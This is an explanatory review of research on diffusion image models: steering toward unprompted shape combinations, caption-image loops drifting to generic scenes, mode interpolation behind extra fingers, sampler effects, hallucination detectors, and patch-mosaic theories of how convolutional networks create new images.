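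The researchers trained small diffusion models on this set and on altered versions of it, then tried to get a chosen combination in two ways. One was to type the caption. The other was steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, v, to the text embedding. To find v, they took images of the target, added noise to them and, without changing the network, adjusted v to minimise the average of

|true noise − estimated noise(noisy image, embedding + v)|².

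The result is usually an embedding that no prompt produces. Another method added a vector to the activations at the narrowest layer of the U-Net. Classifiers then checked the shapes and colours in the generated pictures. The target's "reachability" was the share of pictures with exactly the right combination.

With the standard set, typing the caption and steering the embedding each succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Steering at the narrowest layer worked less well the more the target differed from the starting prompt.

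The altered sets produced larger differences. In one series, the researchers made a single element, such as a square in front, rarer while keeping the total at 54,000 images. Reachability declined slowly until the element appeared in about 1 per cent of images, or 540, and then fell steeply. When no training image had a square in front, prompts failed completely, but steering the embedding still worked more than half the time. The training images had shown squares only partly covered by another shape, so the model must have combined information from several images to draw a whole square.

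In another training set, the shape at the back was blue if and only if it was a circle. Prompts for a blue triangle or a red circle at the back worked badly because the model had learned the colour and shape together. Steering separated them moderately well. Adding some images of other blue shapes to the training set quickly made it easier to generate blue shapes that weren't circles and, to a lesser extent, circles in other colours.

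So a model can contain pictures that prompts don't reach, as Swanson believed about Loab. But English can describe these pictures in seven words, as in "a red triangle behind a green square". The fault lies in the connection that training made between the words and the shapes. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found similar failures in Stable Diffusion, which had trouble drawing a person walking to the left or a rainbow in shades of grey, and steering improved both.

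Their experiment with incomplete captions bears more directly on unnamed concepts. They left the training images unchanged but removed details from the captions, such as the triangle's colour in "a triangle behind a green square". Prompts for the missing colour then produced it about as often as chance. Steering did better, but its success also fell quickly as more details were removed. When the captions gave fewer than two of the four details, average reachability was below 30 per cent by either method.

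Removing words from the captions made a large difference to steering, even though steering can use embeddings that no words produce. The difference should have been small if a network formed a separate, usable concept for every visual regularity, mentioned or not. The models still drew coloured shapes, so they had learned that back shapes come in certain colours, but a fixed vector often couldn't select a particular colour. Language in the training data apparently helps a model to separate things that vary independently. This counts against expecting a captioned model to hold a large stock of distinct concepts that no caption mentions.

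This result is not decisive, because adding one fixed vector is only one way to control a network, and another method might have found the colour. The models were also small, and their world held only 54 kinds of picture. In practice, steering also requires a collection of images of the target, so it can help someone generate something they already have pictures of, but it can't discover something new.

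### Captions in a loop

Researchers can also study what language does to images by passing every image through a caption. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL generated an image from a prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a caption of at most 50 words, which became the next prompt. The loop ran for 100 rounds.

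To get very different starting points, the researchers had a language model write one-sentence scenes of up to 30 words. In each of 2,000 rounds, they replaced the sentence most similar to the others if they found a more distinctive one. They ran each of the final 100 sentences at seven settings of LLaVA's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, for 700 runs in total.

One run began with a description of a prime minister studying strategy documents for a fragile peace deal. The first picture showed what might have been a politician in front of a newspaper. Later pictures showed people reading in a library. The library then became grander, and the run ended with a luxurious red room.

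To measure this drift, Hintze and colleagues turned each caption into a list of 384 numbers and calculated the cosine distance between lists, which is 0 for two that point in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. The final captions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from the sentences that started the runs. Those 100 sentences, chosen to be as unlike each other as possible, were about 0.90 apart, so a typical run ended almost as far from its starting sentence as from an unrelated one. After about 20 rounds, the distance between one caption and the next leveled off at around 0.13 for the lowest temperatures and 0.22 for the highest. It never reached zero, so the runs settled into a kind of scene rather than a single picture.

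Different runs kept ending in the same kinds of scene. Grouping all 700 final captions by similarity gave 12 clusters, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, city streets at night, palatial interiors, rustic buildings, pastoral villages, and food and domestic scenes. Hintze and colleagues call the style "visual elevator music".

The number 12 is less exact than it sounds. The researchers sorted the captions into more and more clusters until adding another no longer improved the fit much, a method that gives some number for almost any data. It gave about 15 to 20 clusters for each temperature separately, more than for all temperatures together, although the full collection can't contain fewer kinds of scene than one part of it. The researchers take the lower total as a sign that the temperatures share the same motifs. The pictures support that, but some motifs are broad, such as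 "natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting", and the paper overstates the similarity when it calls the endpoints "nearly identical". Clustering the starting sentences the same way would have given a useful baseline.

Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of four image generators and four captioning models, running each combination 40 times, and got generic scenes every time. The choice of captioning model explained 13.6 per cent of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to the next. The choice of generator explained 0.2 per cent, and particular combinations of the two another 0.8 per cent. These choices left about 85 per cent unexplained. The analysis covered only how much the content changed, so it can't show which model was responsible for the recurring lighthouses.

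Some runs continued for 1,000 rounds, though the researchers did not analyse these systematically. According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the pictures became consistent after about 100 rounds but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Such jumps would be hard to detect in the main experiment. If each run had a 1 in 500 chance of leaving its motif in any round, 82 per cent of runs would show no change over 100 rounds.

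### Why the loop ends in familiar scenes

The drift in the study came entirely from passing content back and forth between two models, neither of which was being trained. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) nonetheless presents the study as a partial answer to what will happen when AI systems train on their own output.

A small calculation shows how this can eliminate strange pictures even if the generator makes them often. Suppose that there are only two kinds of picture, odd objects and lighthouses. When the captioner describes an odd object, the next picture is another odd object half the time and a lighthouse the other half. When it describes a lighthouse, the next picture is a lighthouse 99 times out of 100. In the long run, the number of changes in each direction must balance:

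share of odd objects × 0.5 = share of lighthouses × 0.01.

Therefore, 1 picture in 51 shows an odd object, however the run began. That share depends on how often each kind of picture stays the same kind when it is captioned and redrawn. "A lighthouse in a storm" is short, and nearly every picture drawn from it will lead to much the same caption.

Hintze and colleagues compare this with experiments in which people pass a story or drawing along a chain from memory. The content drifts towards what the participants already expect, much as the loop drifts towards what is common in its training data. Hintze told Scimex that the motifs largely reflect "what we take pictures of". The instructions and settings probably contributed too. LLaVA had to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which encourages storms and dramatic light, and the guidance scale of 7.5 pushed each picture towards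 a clear example of its caption. The 50-word limit on captions removed detail. The researchers tried longer captions with a newer generator, but found that their distance measurements were not comparable between short and long texts.

Wolfram's random embeddings produced wrong faces, headless torsos and objects that nobody could identify, while the loop produced cathedrals. This is partly because the loop's generator received only embeddings of real sentences. The captions would also filter out much of the strangeness that did appear. If a picture showed something halfway between a lamp and a shellfish, LLaVA might well write "an ornate lamp", and the next picture would show an ornate lamp. Captioning models have produced nearly uniform descriptions of ambiguous galaxies.

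The loop also lost ordinary subjects such as the prime minister and the peace deal, which are easy to name, so a subject's disappearance doesn't show that words can't describe it. The loop tends to keep whatever a short caption can easily convey. A single round would be a fairer test of whether words can convey Wolfram's unplaceable objects. One group of people could describe the objects at whatever length they liked, a generator could draw new pictures from the descriptions, and a second group could try to match each new picture to its original.

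## Small diffusion models that mix their training examples

Wolfram's random embeddings were abnormal inputs, and nobody could compare the resulting pictures with billions of training images. Researchers can avoid both problems by making the training set themselves and giving the trained model only ordinary starting noise. If every training image follows a rule, a program can pick out the generated images that break it.

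*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model trained on 5,000 small black-and-white images, each divided into three columns. The first column could hold only a triangle, the second only a square and the third only a pentagon, and each shape appeared half the time. No training image therefore had two of the same shape, but about 5 per cent of the model's images did. The experiment is about images that the training data rules out, which can still be easy to describe, for example as "two squares".

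### Numbers between clusters

To find the cause, Aithal and colleagues replaced the images with single numbers. They drew 50,000 training numbers from three Gaussian clusters centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The value 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centre. In 100 million draws from these clusters, fewer than one on average should fall more than six standard deviations from every centre. The researchers generated 100 million numbers with the trained model, and some landed in the gaps between the clusters.

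A mode is a region where the data is concentrated. In mode interpolation, the model blends two plausible data points into an output that has almost no chance of occurring in the data. The output is θx + (1 − θ)y, where x and y are the two points and θ is between 0 and 1. For example, if x = 1, y = 2 and θ = 0.5, the output is 1.5.

Numbers in the gaps became rarer when the model had more training data or used more denoising steps. After the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell in the wider gap between 2 and 4 than in the gap between 1 and 2. They also trained a model on 25 clusters arranged in a square grid on a plane. Samples appeared between neighbouring clusters but hardly ever along the grid's diagonals, so the model was mixing only nearest neighbours. The same was true after they turned the grid by 45 degrees.

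Finally, they trained a larger model on 5,000 photographs from a collection of 190 people opening and closing their hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. The images were otherwise sharp, so the model had learned skin, nails and lighting well. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, by Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), calls this kind of fault a structural hallucination, in which an image has the wrong structure even though its statistics are right.

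### The jump in the score

The clusters of numbers are simple enough for us to calculate the true score, the push that makes a number more probable. For a single cluster with centre m and variance 0.05² = 0.0025, it is

score = (m − x) / 0.0025.

Just below 1.5, almost all of the push comes from the cluster at 1, so the score is about (1 − 1.5) / 0.0025 = −200, while just above 1.5 it comes almost entirely from the cluster at 2, and the score is about +200. Very close to the midpoint, both pushes matter, each weighted by the probability that its cluster produced x. At 1.49 the cluster at 2 has a weight of only 1.8 per cent, and the score is −189. The score rises to 0 at 1.5, where the pushes cancel, and to +189 at 1.51.

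A neural network tends to learn a gentler curve than this. Suppose it gets the score right at 1.4 and 1.6, where the true values are −160 and +160, but joins them with a straight line. Its score at 1.49 will be −16, less than a tenth of the true value. If a number is still near the midpoint late in generation, the steps may then end before it reaches either cluster. The error matters less early in generation, because heavy noise blurs the clusters together and makes the true curve gentle too.

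Aithal and colleagues plotted the learned scores and found this kind of smoothing. When they generated samples with the exact score instead of the network's estimate, none fell in the gaps. This is the best evidence in their paper, because they changed only one part of the procedure and the fault disappeared.

In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) deliberately smoothed the score learned by a network trained on three clusters of numbers. In one test they penalised large weights, which limits how steep a curve the network can learn, and in another they gave it less data. Both changes produced more impossible numbers. The connection was weaker for photographs of hands, where errors in the score accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in how often faults occurred.

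In the pictures of shapes, averaging the pixels of an image with a square at the top and an image with a square at the bottom would give two grey squares, but the model drew two white ones. Aithal and colleagues therefore think the mixing happens in the network's internal activations. They used t-SNE, a method for showing long lists of numbers as points on a plane, to plot the activations at the narrowest layer of the U-Net. Images with two squares fell between images with a square at the top and images with one at the bottom.

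This is fairly weak evidence, though they regard it as confirmation. t-SNE can distort the distances between groups of points, and halfway between "top" and "bottom" could just as well mean one square in the middle, which would be a valid image. A network that draws one part of a picture regardless of the rest could also add a second square or an extra limb.

### Deterministic and noisy sampling

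DDIM, a popular and faster way of generating images, leaves out the fresh noise that the original method adds at every step, so the starting noise alone determines the image. Both methods can use the same trained network.

In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often each sampling method produced the wrong number of objects or fingers. One training set had 30,000 images with at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon. Another had 30,000 computer-rendered scenes with at most one mug, one apple and one clock on a table. The third had 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers showing. The researchers trained software to do the counting.

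| Training images | Wrong count, noisy sampling | Wrong count, deterministic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 0.6% | 2.2–3.8% |
| Mugs, apples and clocks | 5.0% | 7.9–10.0% |
| Hands | 10.8% | 13.0–16.0% |

The comparison is not entirely fair, because noisy sampling used 1,000 steps and deterministic sampling only 25 to 100. Extra steps reduced errors for shapes and household objects. For hands, however, going from 25 to 100 steps with the simpler deterministic method raised the share of wrong counts from 13.0 to 14.6 per cent. This is probably because the share of hands too distorted to count fell from 18.1 to 10.6 per cent, so more hands were clear enough to have a wrong count. Among countable hands, the error rate rose only from 15.8 to 16.3 per cent. Fu and colleagues suggest instead that the extra steps may amplify small local inconsistencies.

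Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, tested the effect of steps directly on a grid of 25 clusters. Deterministic sampling left more samples in the gaps however many steps it used. Their explanation divides generation into two stages. A sample first moves quickly towards the line that joins its two nearest clusters, then along that line towards one of them. At the midpoint of the line the two pulls cancel. A sample slightly to one side drifts away from the midpoint, but slowly at first, at a rate that depends on

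λ = d² / 4v − 1,

where d is the distance between the clusters and v is the variance of each cluster, including the noise that remains. For clusters 1 apart, λ is 0 when v is 0.25, and it rises to 99 at the end of generation, when v is 0.0025. A sample that is still very close to the midpoint at a late stage may not get away in time. In noisy sampling, the random kicks can knock it off the balance point.

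The experiments fit this account. Ashiq and colleagues placed samples on the lines between clusters with nine of the 50 deterministic steps left. Samples tended to get stuck if their distance from the midpoint was less than about 15 per cent of the distance between the clusters, but noisy sampling freed many of them. Adding a few noisy steps to the end of deterministic sampling also helped.

The geometry also explains why the diagonals of the grid stay nearly empty. If neighbouring clusters are 1 apart, the midpoint between them is 0.5 from both and at least 1.12 from any other, so a sample there only has to stay balanced in one direction. The centre of a grid cell is 0.71 from all four corners, so a sample there would have to stay balanced in two directions at once.

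Ashiq and colleagues' proofs assume the exact score, so they present their theory partly as a correction to the idea that smoothing causes the fault. But with the exact score, the right starting noise and sufficiently small steps, deterministic and noisy sampling both reproduce the data's own distribution. For two clusters at 1 and 2, only about one sample in a billion would then land in the gap, more than six standard deviations from both clusters. Deterministic sampling would multiply a tiny distance from the midpoint by more than 10²⁰ before the end, so a sample would have to be almost perfectly balanced between the clusters to stay there.

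Samples must get stuck much more easily than that, and a smoothed score would explain why. An appendix to the same paper shows that errors in the score can slow a sample's escape, or even make samples settle at the midpoint, though noise can still push them out. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since smoothing helps to trap samples between clusters and leaving out the noise removes one way of escaping.

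### Do the models know when they are wrong?

Aithal and colleagues noticed that the denoiser's estimate of the final value settles towards the end of generation for valid numbers but keeps fluctuating for numbers in the gaps. They turned this into a test by calculating the trajectory variance, which is the average squared difference between each estimate and the mean estimate over a stretch of steps.

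The steep score explains the fluctuation. When the remaining noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, moving a sample from 1.49 to 1.51 changes the exact score's estimate of its final value from 1.30 to 1.70. Near the centre of a cluster, a move of the same size changes the estimate by only 0.01.

In the synthetic experiments, discarding samples with a high trajectory variance removed over 95 per cent of the impossible ones and kept 96 per cent of the valid ones. On images of hands, the filter removed 80 per cent of the faulty ones and kept 81 per cent of the good ones. The researchers also repeatedly trained new models on the output of earlier ones. Samples from the gaps became training data, and after 20 rounds the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Filtering the samples before each round slowed this decline.

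When a diffusion model hallucinates, its calculation contains information about the error that someone else can extract. Aithal and colleagues' claim that diffusion models "know" when they hallucinate is true only in this sense. Ordinary sampling does not use this information, and outputs 1.5 just as it outputs 1. The researchers also had to choose which steps to measure for each kind of data. They used the last 15 for single numbers, but a much earlier stretch for shapes, whose layout settles about 30 per cent of the way through. A fluctuating estimate shows only that the denoiser has not converged on one output, not that the network represents a rule such as "hands have five fingers" and detects that an image breaks it.

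The fluctuation is evidence against treating these samples as unnamed concepts. If the network had learned 1.5 as a separate possibility, its estimate should settle there, as it does at 1 or 2.

Later tests of the filter were much less successful. Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, tuned the filter's settings and discarded the 10 per cent of images with the highest variance. This removed 12 and 18 per cent of the errors in two sets of shapes, and 9 per cent of the faulty hands. Discarding 10 per cent of the images at random would remove about 10 per cent of the errors.

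Sobieski and colleagues found that trajectory variance worked well for hands but poorly elsewhere. Its ROC AUC was 0.53 for human faces and 0.58 for shapes. ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty image scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The team generated the shapes with the original researchers' code but also counted misplaced shapes as errors, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. Still, a signal that depends this much on the data and the model is weak evidence that diffusion models in general can detect their own errors.

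### Hands with too many ways to vary

Sobieski and colleagues offer another explanation for faulty hands, based on local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent ways in which an image can change slightly and still be one of the images the model generates. Suppose a model draws a clock with a single hand. If only the angle of the hand can change, the picture's local intrinsic dimension is 1, even if it has thousands of pixels. If the hand can also grow longer, the dimension is 2.

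A denoiser can estimate this number. The software adds a little noise to a finished image and measures the squared error in the denoiser's estimate of that noise. The denoiser can detect noise that makes the picture invalid, such as speckles on the clock face, but not noise that only turns the hand, because the result is another valid clock. Each free direction therefore adds about 1 to the error, as long as the noise is weak enough.

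Sobieski and colleagues generated 128 images of hands and had a person label the faulty ones. The faulty hands tended to have a higher estimated dimension, and this measure separated good hands from bad ones better than trajectory variance did. The researchers conclude that the model has added directions of change that real hands lack, as if the number of fingers or thumbs could vary. They also mapped which pixels contributed most to the estimate, and at some noise levels these were concentrated around the fault.

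They then changed the sampling procedure to push images towards a lower estimated dimension during a short part of generation. The share of faulty hands fell from 29.3 to 9.0 per cent, and the share of faulty shape images fell from 25.8 to 9.4 per cent. This result is better evidence than a correlation, but the paper also shows that lowering the estimate pushes images towards nearby peaks of probability, which could reduce faults whether or not the extra directions exist.

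The grid of 25 clusters suggests that this matters. Its points can vary in both dimensions of the plane, so there is no spare dimension to remove, but the correction still reduced the share of samples in the gaps from 20.2 to 8.9 per cent.

The clusters of single numbers show how a high estimate can arise without any additional freedom to vary. With the exact score and noise of standard deviation 0.05, the squared error averages about 0.25 for a sample at 1 and about 25 for a sample at 1.5, though a single number can't vary in 25 independent ways. The error at 1.5 is large because the denoiser treats the sample as a noisy version of 1 or 2, both far away. In this example, at least, the high estimated dimension and the fluctuating estimate both come from the same steep score. For hands, the estimate could reflect a number of fingers that can vary freely, a position between clusters, or some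 of each.

### Wrong hands, wrong faces and large models

Mode interpolation explains an image best when we can identify which training images the model mixed. Triaridis and colleagues give the example of a hand with two thumbs, seen from the back, which could be a mixture of a left hand and a right hand. But they also found hands with five fingers and no thumb, which don't fit between any of the categories in their training set.

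Extra fingers are harder to explain than extra thumbs. Every hand in the training set has five fingers, so mixing finger counts can only give five. The model would have to mix finger positions, perhaps by keeping some fingers from one pose and some from another. Aithal and colleagues point out the similarity to the second square, but they don't identify the clusters of hands or measure the score between them.

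Triaridis and colleagues tested a remedy that follows from the theory. At each step, a classifier picks the category that the unfinished image most resembles, and guidance pushes the image towards it. This removed 74 per cent of the errors on images that should contain only one kind of shape, and 45 per cent on images of hands, which were divided into four categories by left or right and palm or back. It also reduced faults that aren't mixtures of categories, so its success doesn't prove that mixing categories caused the faults.

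Eliminating interpolation altogether would also remove useful variety. Interpolating between two skin tones in the training photographs gives a good hand, but interpolating between two finger positions may give an impossible one. The mathematics of mixing doesn't distinguish these cases. The impossible hand is a fault because of human anatomy, which the model can learn only from its examples.

There is less evidence about faces. Sobieski and colleagues judged 8.2 per cent of the faces from an ordinary face model to be faulty, and their correction roughly halved that share. But estimated dimension was a weak guide to which faces were faulty, with a ROC AUC of only 0.60. This evidence applies less directly to Wolfram's wrong faces, because they came from random embeddings. Mode interpolation shows that a diffusion model can make structural errors with normal input, but we can't infer from it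 how much of the damage in Wolfram's pictures came from the abnormal input.

For large models, researchers usually can't establish that an image is impossible. The web contains drawings of four-fingered cartoon characters and photographs of partly hidden hands, so when Fu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ten prompts for hands, they counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors. Changing the number of steps and the sampling method had much the same effects as in their small hand model. This is encouraging for the theory, but different causes could produce the same trend, and nobody outside the company that trained the model can search its training data for images it might have mixed.

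Sobieski and colleagues tried their correction on Stable Diffusion XL, using a prompt chosen because it produced realistic hands with obvious faults. Three people judged 64 images for each method, and the share with faults fell from 77.1 to 53.1 per cent. The researchers could usually find a setting that repaired a particular hand, but no single setting worked for every image. They suspect this is because the training data is so varied. A hand with an extra finger on a plain background might have the same estimated dimension as a normal hand in front of an elaborate pattern.

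## New images assembled from patches of training images

Aithal and colleagues could calculate the exact score for their clusters of numbers because they had designed the clusters. For photographs there is no formula to calculate it from, only a finite set of training images. A model that follows the exact score for that set can only reproduce those images.

Every new picture from a diffusion model, whether a good face or a hand with six fingers, therefore depends on the network failing to learn that score. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2025) worked out what one kind of failure should produce, then used the result to predict individual pictures from trained networks.

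### Why a perfect denoiser copies

If the training images are the only clean images that could lie under the noise, the denoiser's best estimate is their weighted average:

estimated clean image = Σ weight × training image, with weight ∝ exp(−d² / 2b²).

The sum runs over the training set, and the weights add up to 1. As before, a and b are the amounts of picture and noise in the noisy image. The distance d is measured from the noisy image to a times the training image. Each weight is the probability that the noisy image began as that training image. The exact score averages the pulls towards the training images in the same way:

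score = Σ weight × (a × training image − noisy image) / b².

Suppose that the values of d² for two training images differ by 2. When b is 1, the nearer image has e¹, or about 2.7, times the weight of the other, so the estimate is a blend of both. When b has fallen to 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, and the estimate is the nearer image. Moving towards a training image also raises that image's weight, which strengthens the pull towards it. By the end, one image has all the weight, and the model outputs a copy of it.

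Large models rarely copy their training images. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) attributes this mainly to developers stopping training before copying begins. The number of training steps before a model starts to copy grows in proportion to the number of training images. If copying began after a day of training on 2,000 images, it would take about 2,700 years to begin with two billion. But early stopping doesn't explain why the new images are good, since, as Marion and Wu point out, a model that output pure noise would never copy anything either. To explain that, we also need to know what the imperfect score looks like.

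### A score that depends on a neighbourhood

Kamb and Ganguli studied networks built from convolutions, which have two restrictions. To decide one pixel, such a network can use only a limited area around it, called the receptive field. It also applies the same rule at every position, so if the input shifts three pixels to the left, the output does too. (Mathematicians call this equivariance.) Kamb and Ganguli derived the best score that a network with these restrictions can have. It looks like the exact score, with patches in place of whole images:

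score at a pixel = Σ weight × (a × centre of training patch − noisy pixel) / b², with weight ∝ exp(−d² / 2b²).

The sum now runs over every patch of a given size, from every position in every training image. The distance d is between the noisy patch around the pixel and the training patch multiplied by a. The formula compares the noisy patch with every training patch, calculates how likely each is to be its origin, and moves the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the likely ones.

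A network that treats all positions alike but uses the whole picture can only output shifted copies of training images. A network that uses only a neighbourhood but has information about position can combine patches from different images, as long as each stays in its original place. It could combine an eye from one face with a mouth from another, but could not put the eye on the chin. A network that treats all positions alike and uses only a neighbourhood can place any patch anywhere. At each step, distant parts of the picture move towards training patches independently, so one part can become a sleeve while another becomes a trouser leg.

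Kamb and Ganguli also proved that, if the process settles down, every pixel in the finished picture equals the centre of a training patch that matches the area around that pixel at least as closely as any other. They call such a picture a patch mosaic. Neighbouring patches must roughly match where they overlap, so the mosaic looks consistent close up even if the whole resembles no training image.

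### Mosaics from one black and one white image

The simplest example in the paper has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The exact score can produce only those two images. For the patch formula, the training set contains just two different patches, and the closer match to any patch is the colour that most of its nine pixels have. In a finished image, every pixel must therefore have the majority colour of the patch around it. This means that at least four of its eight neighbours must share its colour. (The example joins opposite edges of the image, so every pixel has eight neighbours.)

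A single black pixel on white breaks this rule. So does a black square, because its corner pixels have only three black neighbours. But cutting the corners off a 4-by-4 square leaves a roundish dot of 12 pixels that follows the rule. A 32-by-32 image has room for 36 of these dots with white gaps between them, and each dot can be present or absent. That gives 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, permitted images, and stripes and irregular blobs add many more. The number of dots that fit is proportional to the area of the image, so the number of permitted images grows exponentially with the area.

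Neither training image contains an edge between black and white, but nearly all of these pictures are full of such edges. A mosaic can therefore contain forms absent from the training data, even though the formula only moves pixels towards training patches.

### Predicting a network's pictures

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained networks on four sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10) and celebrities' faces (CelebA). They used a U-Net without attention and a ResNet made of eight stacked convolutional layers.

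The theory doesn't predict how large the patches should be. The trained networks used a wide area early in generation and narrowed it to 3 by 3 pixels by the last few steps, so Kamb and Ganguli fitted a patch size for each step. They gave the network and the formula the same starting noise and compared the two finished pictures pixel by pixel. Their measure was r², which is 1 when one picture predicts the other perfectly and 0 when there is no linear relationship. As a baseline, they also compared the network's pictures with those from the exact score, which are always copies. These are the medians over 100 pictures:

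| Training images | U-Net: patches | U-Net: copies | ResNet: patches | ResNet: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothes | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Animals and vehicles | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The 0.90 figure for the U-Net's faces comes from a version of the formula that keeps each patch in its original position. The version that lets patches move reached 0.85.

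The results for digits and clothes are less impressive than they look, because copies already score between 0.61 and 0.80. Animals and vehicles are a harder test, and the patch formula has a much larger advantage there. The match also depends on details of sampling that the theory doesn't explain. The networks made these pictures in 150 steps, and the medians fell to between 0.81 and 0.94 when they used only 20.

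Even so, the formula predicts most of what these networks generate, and it has no learned weights. It consists of training patches and a rule for comparing them, and nothing in it represents a shirt or a face. An image that the formula can predict therefore gives us no reason to think that the network has a concept of what the image shows, whether or not people have a name for it.

The networks trained on clothes drew some trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with more than one toe, and the formula also produced these faults from the same noise. Late in generation, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture develops into a leg doesn't depend on how many legs have already formed further away than that. Patch matching would produce three-legged trousers even if the network had learned the best possible local score, whereas mode interpolation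 requires a network that has smoothed the score.

Attention breaks the theory's main assumption, because it lets every part of a picture affect every other part. Kamb and Ganguli predicted the pictures drawn by a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10, using the patch sizes they had fitted to the ResNet. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for copies. Most often, the network drew a recognisable object that looked cut out of the predicted mosaic, with the background smoothed. Other recognisable objects had little in common with the prediction. Pictures that nobody could interpret tended to match the mosaic closely.

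This is the most relevant observation for unnameable pictures. It suggests that attention normally organises the patches into an object, and that the picture is a mosaic when attention fails to do this. However, Kamb and Ganguli sorted the pictures by eye and don't report how many were of each type.

### Padding and receptive field

Real networks usually handle the edges of a picture by surrounding it with zeros. Any zeros inside a patch indicate its position, so a corner patch can match only training patches from the same corner, and a patch near an edge can match only those at the same distance from that edge. Circular padding instead joins the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom, which leaves no edges to indicate a patch's position.

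When Kamb and Ganguli trained a ResNet on handwritten digits with circular padding, which removes information about position, its pictures looked more like textures and less like single digits. The formula predicted these pictures with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.15 for copies of training images. The training images had not changed, so the loss of information about position must have caused the difference. Without that information, a piece of pen stroke fits equally well anywhere, so the strokes don't have to form one digit in the middle.

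The networks' receptive fields may explain why the U-Net's faces were better structured than the ResNet's. Each layer of the ResNet extends the receptive field by one pixel in every direction, so eight layers cover at most 17 by 17 pixels of a picture 32 pixels wide, and the field of a pixel in the middle does not reach any edge. The U-Net's receptive field covers the whole picture. Its faces were the only pictures for which the formula with fixed positions gave the best predictions, so the U-Net had apparently learned to use position everywhere in the image. For digits, clothes and CIFAR10 photographs, it did not seem to use position far from the edges, although it could have. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that it did so for faces because eyes and mouths are in similar places throughout CelebA.

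A U-Net and a ResNet differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the receptive field. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) made smaller changes to a single U-Net. They trained every version on the same 1,000 CelebA faces and generated pictures from the same noise. Some versions had more or fewer pooling layers, which shrink the image inside the network and so widen the receptive field. Another had fewer channels, which reduces how much information each layer can carry.

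| Version of the U-Net | What it drew |
|---|---|
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training faces |
| Three pooling layers (standard) | New, fairly realistic faces |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurred faces |
| Standard, with circular padding | Pictures that ignored location |

With the same photographs and the same noise, adding or removing one layer determined whether the model produced a copy, a plausible new face or a wrong face. A receptive field that is too small can therefore produce a wrong face even when the input is normal. But Levine and Weiss show examples instead of measurements, and they acknowledge that their training set was small. Copying is unusually easy with 1,000 images, and the version with four pooling layers might well draw new faces if it were trained on a million.

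### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the use of small neighbourhoods to the design of convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025) that this can't be the whole explanation, because transformers also generate new images and aren't restricted to small neighbourhoods. They compared a U-Net and a transformer trained on CIFAR10, measuring how strongly each input pixel affected one output pixel. The two networks relied on similar neighbourhoods, even though attention lets the transformer use the whole picture.

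Both also resembled the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that only multiplies pixel values by fixed numbers and adds up the results. The Wiener filter depends entirely on how pixel values vary together in the training set. It splits the image into independent patterns of variation and keeps this share of each:

share kept = variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise).

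If the noise has variance 1, the Wiener filter keeps 90 per cent of a pattern with variance 9 but only 9 per cent of a pattern with variance 0.1. In varied photographs, a pixel is most closely related to its neighbours, so the filter mostly uses those. Under heavy noise it uses many of them, because each one is unreliable. As the noise fades, the pixel's own value becomes more reliable and the neighbourhood shrinks. The filter predicts this shrinking from the data, whereas Kamb and Ganguli had to measure it in trained networks.

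The neighbourhood a network uses can vary with its training data. In a network trained on centred faces, the estimate for a pixel near one eye also depended on distant areas, consistent with correlations between the two eyes. Lukoianov and colleagues then added a faint letter W to every CIFAR10 image, in the same place but in a random colour, and trained a new U-Net on the altered images. Once the noise was low enough, the pixels that affected the network's output formed a W. This is strong evidence that a U-Net learns from the data which pixels to use, because the architecture was the same and a W is nothing like a square patch.

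They also replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with areas calculated from the data, and tested both formulas against another trained U-Net. These are the average values of r²:

| Prediction | CIFAR10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches (Kamb and Ganguli) | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Areas calculated from the data | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, trained separately | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

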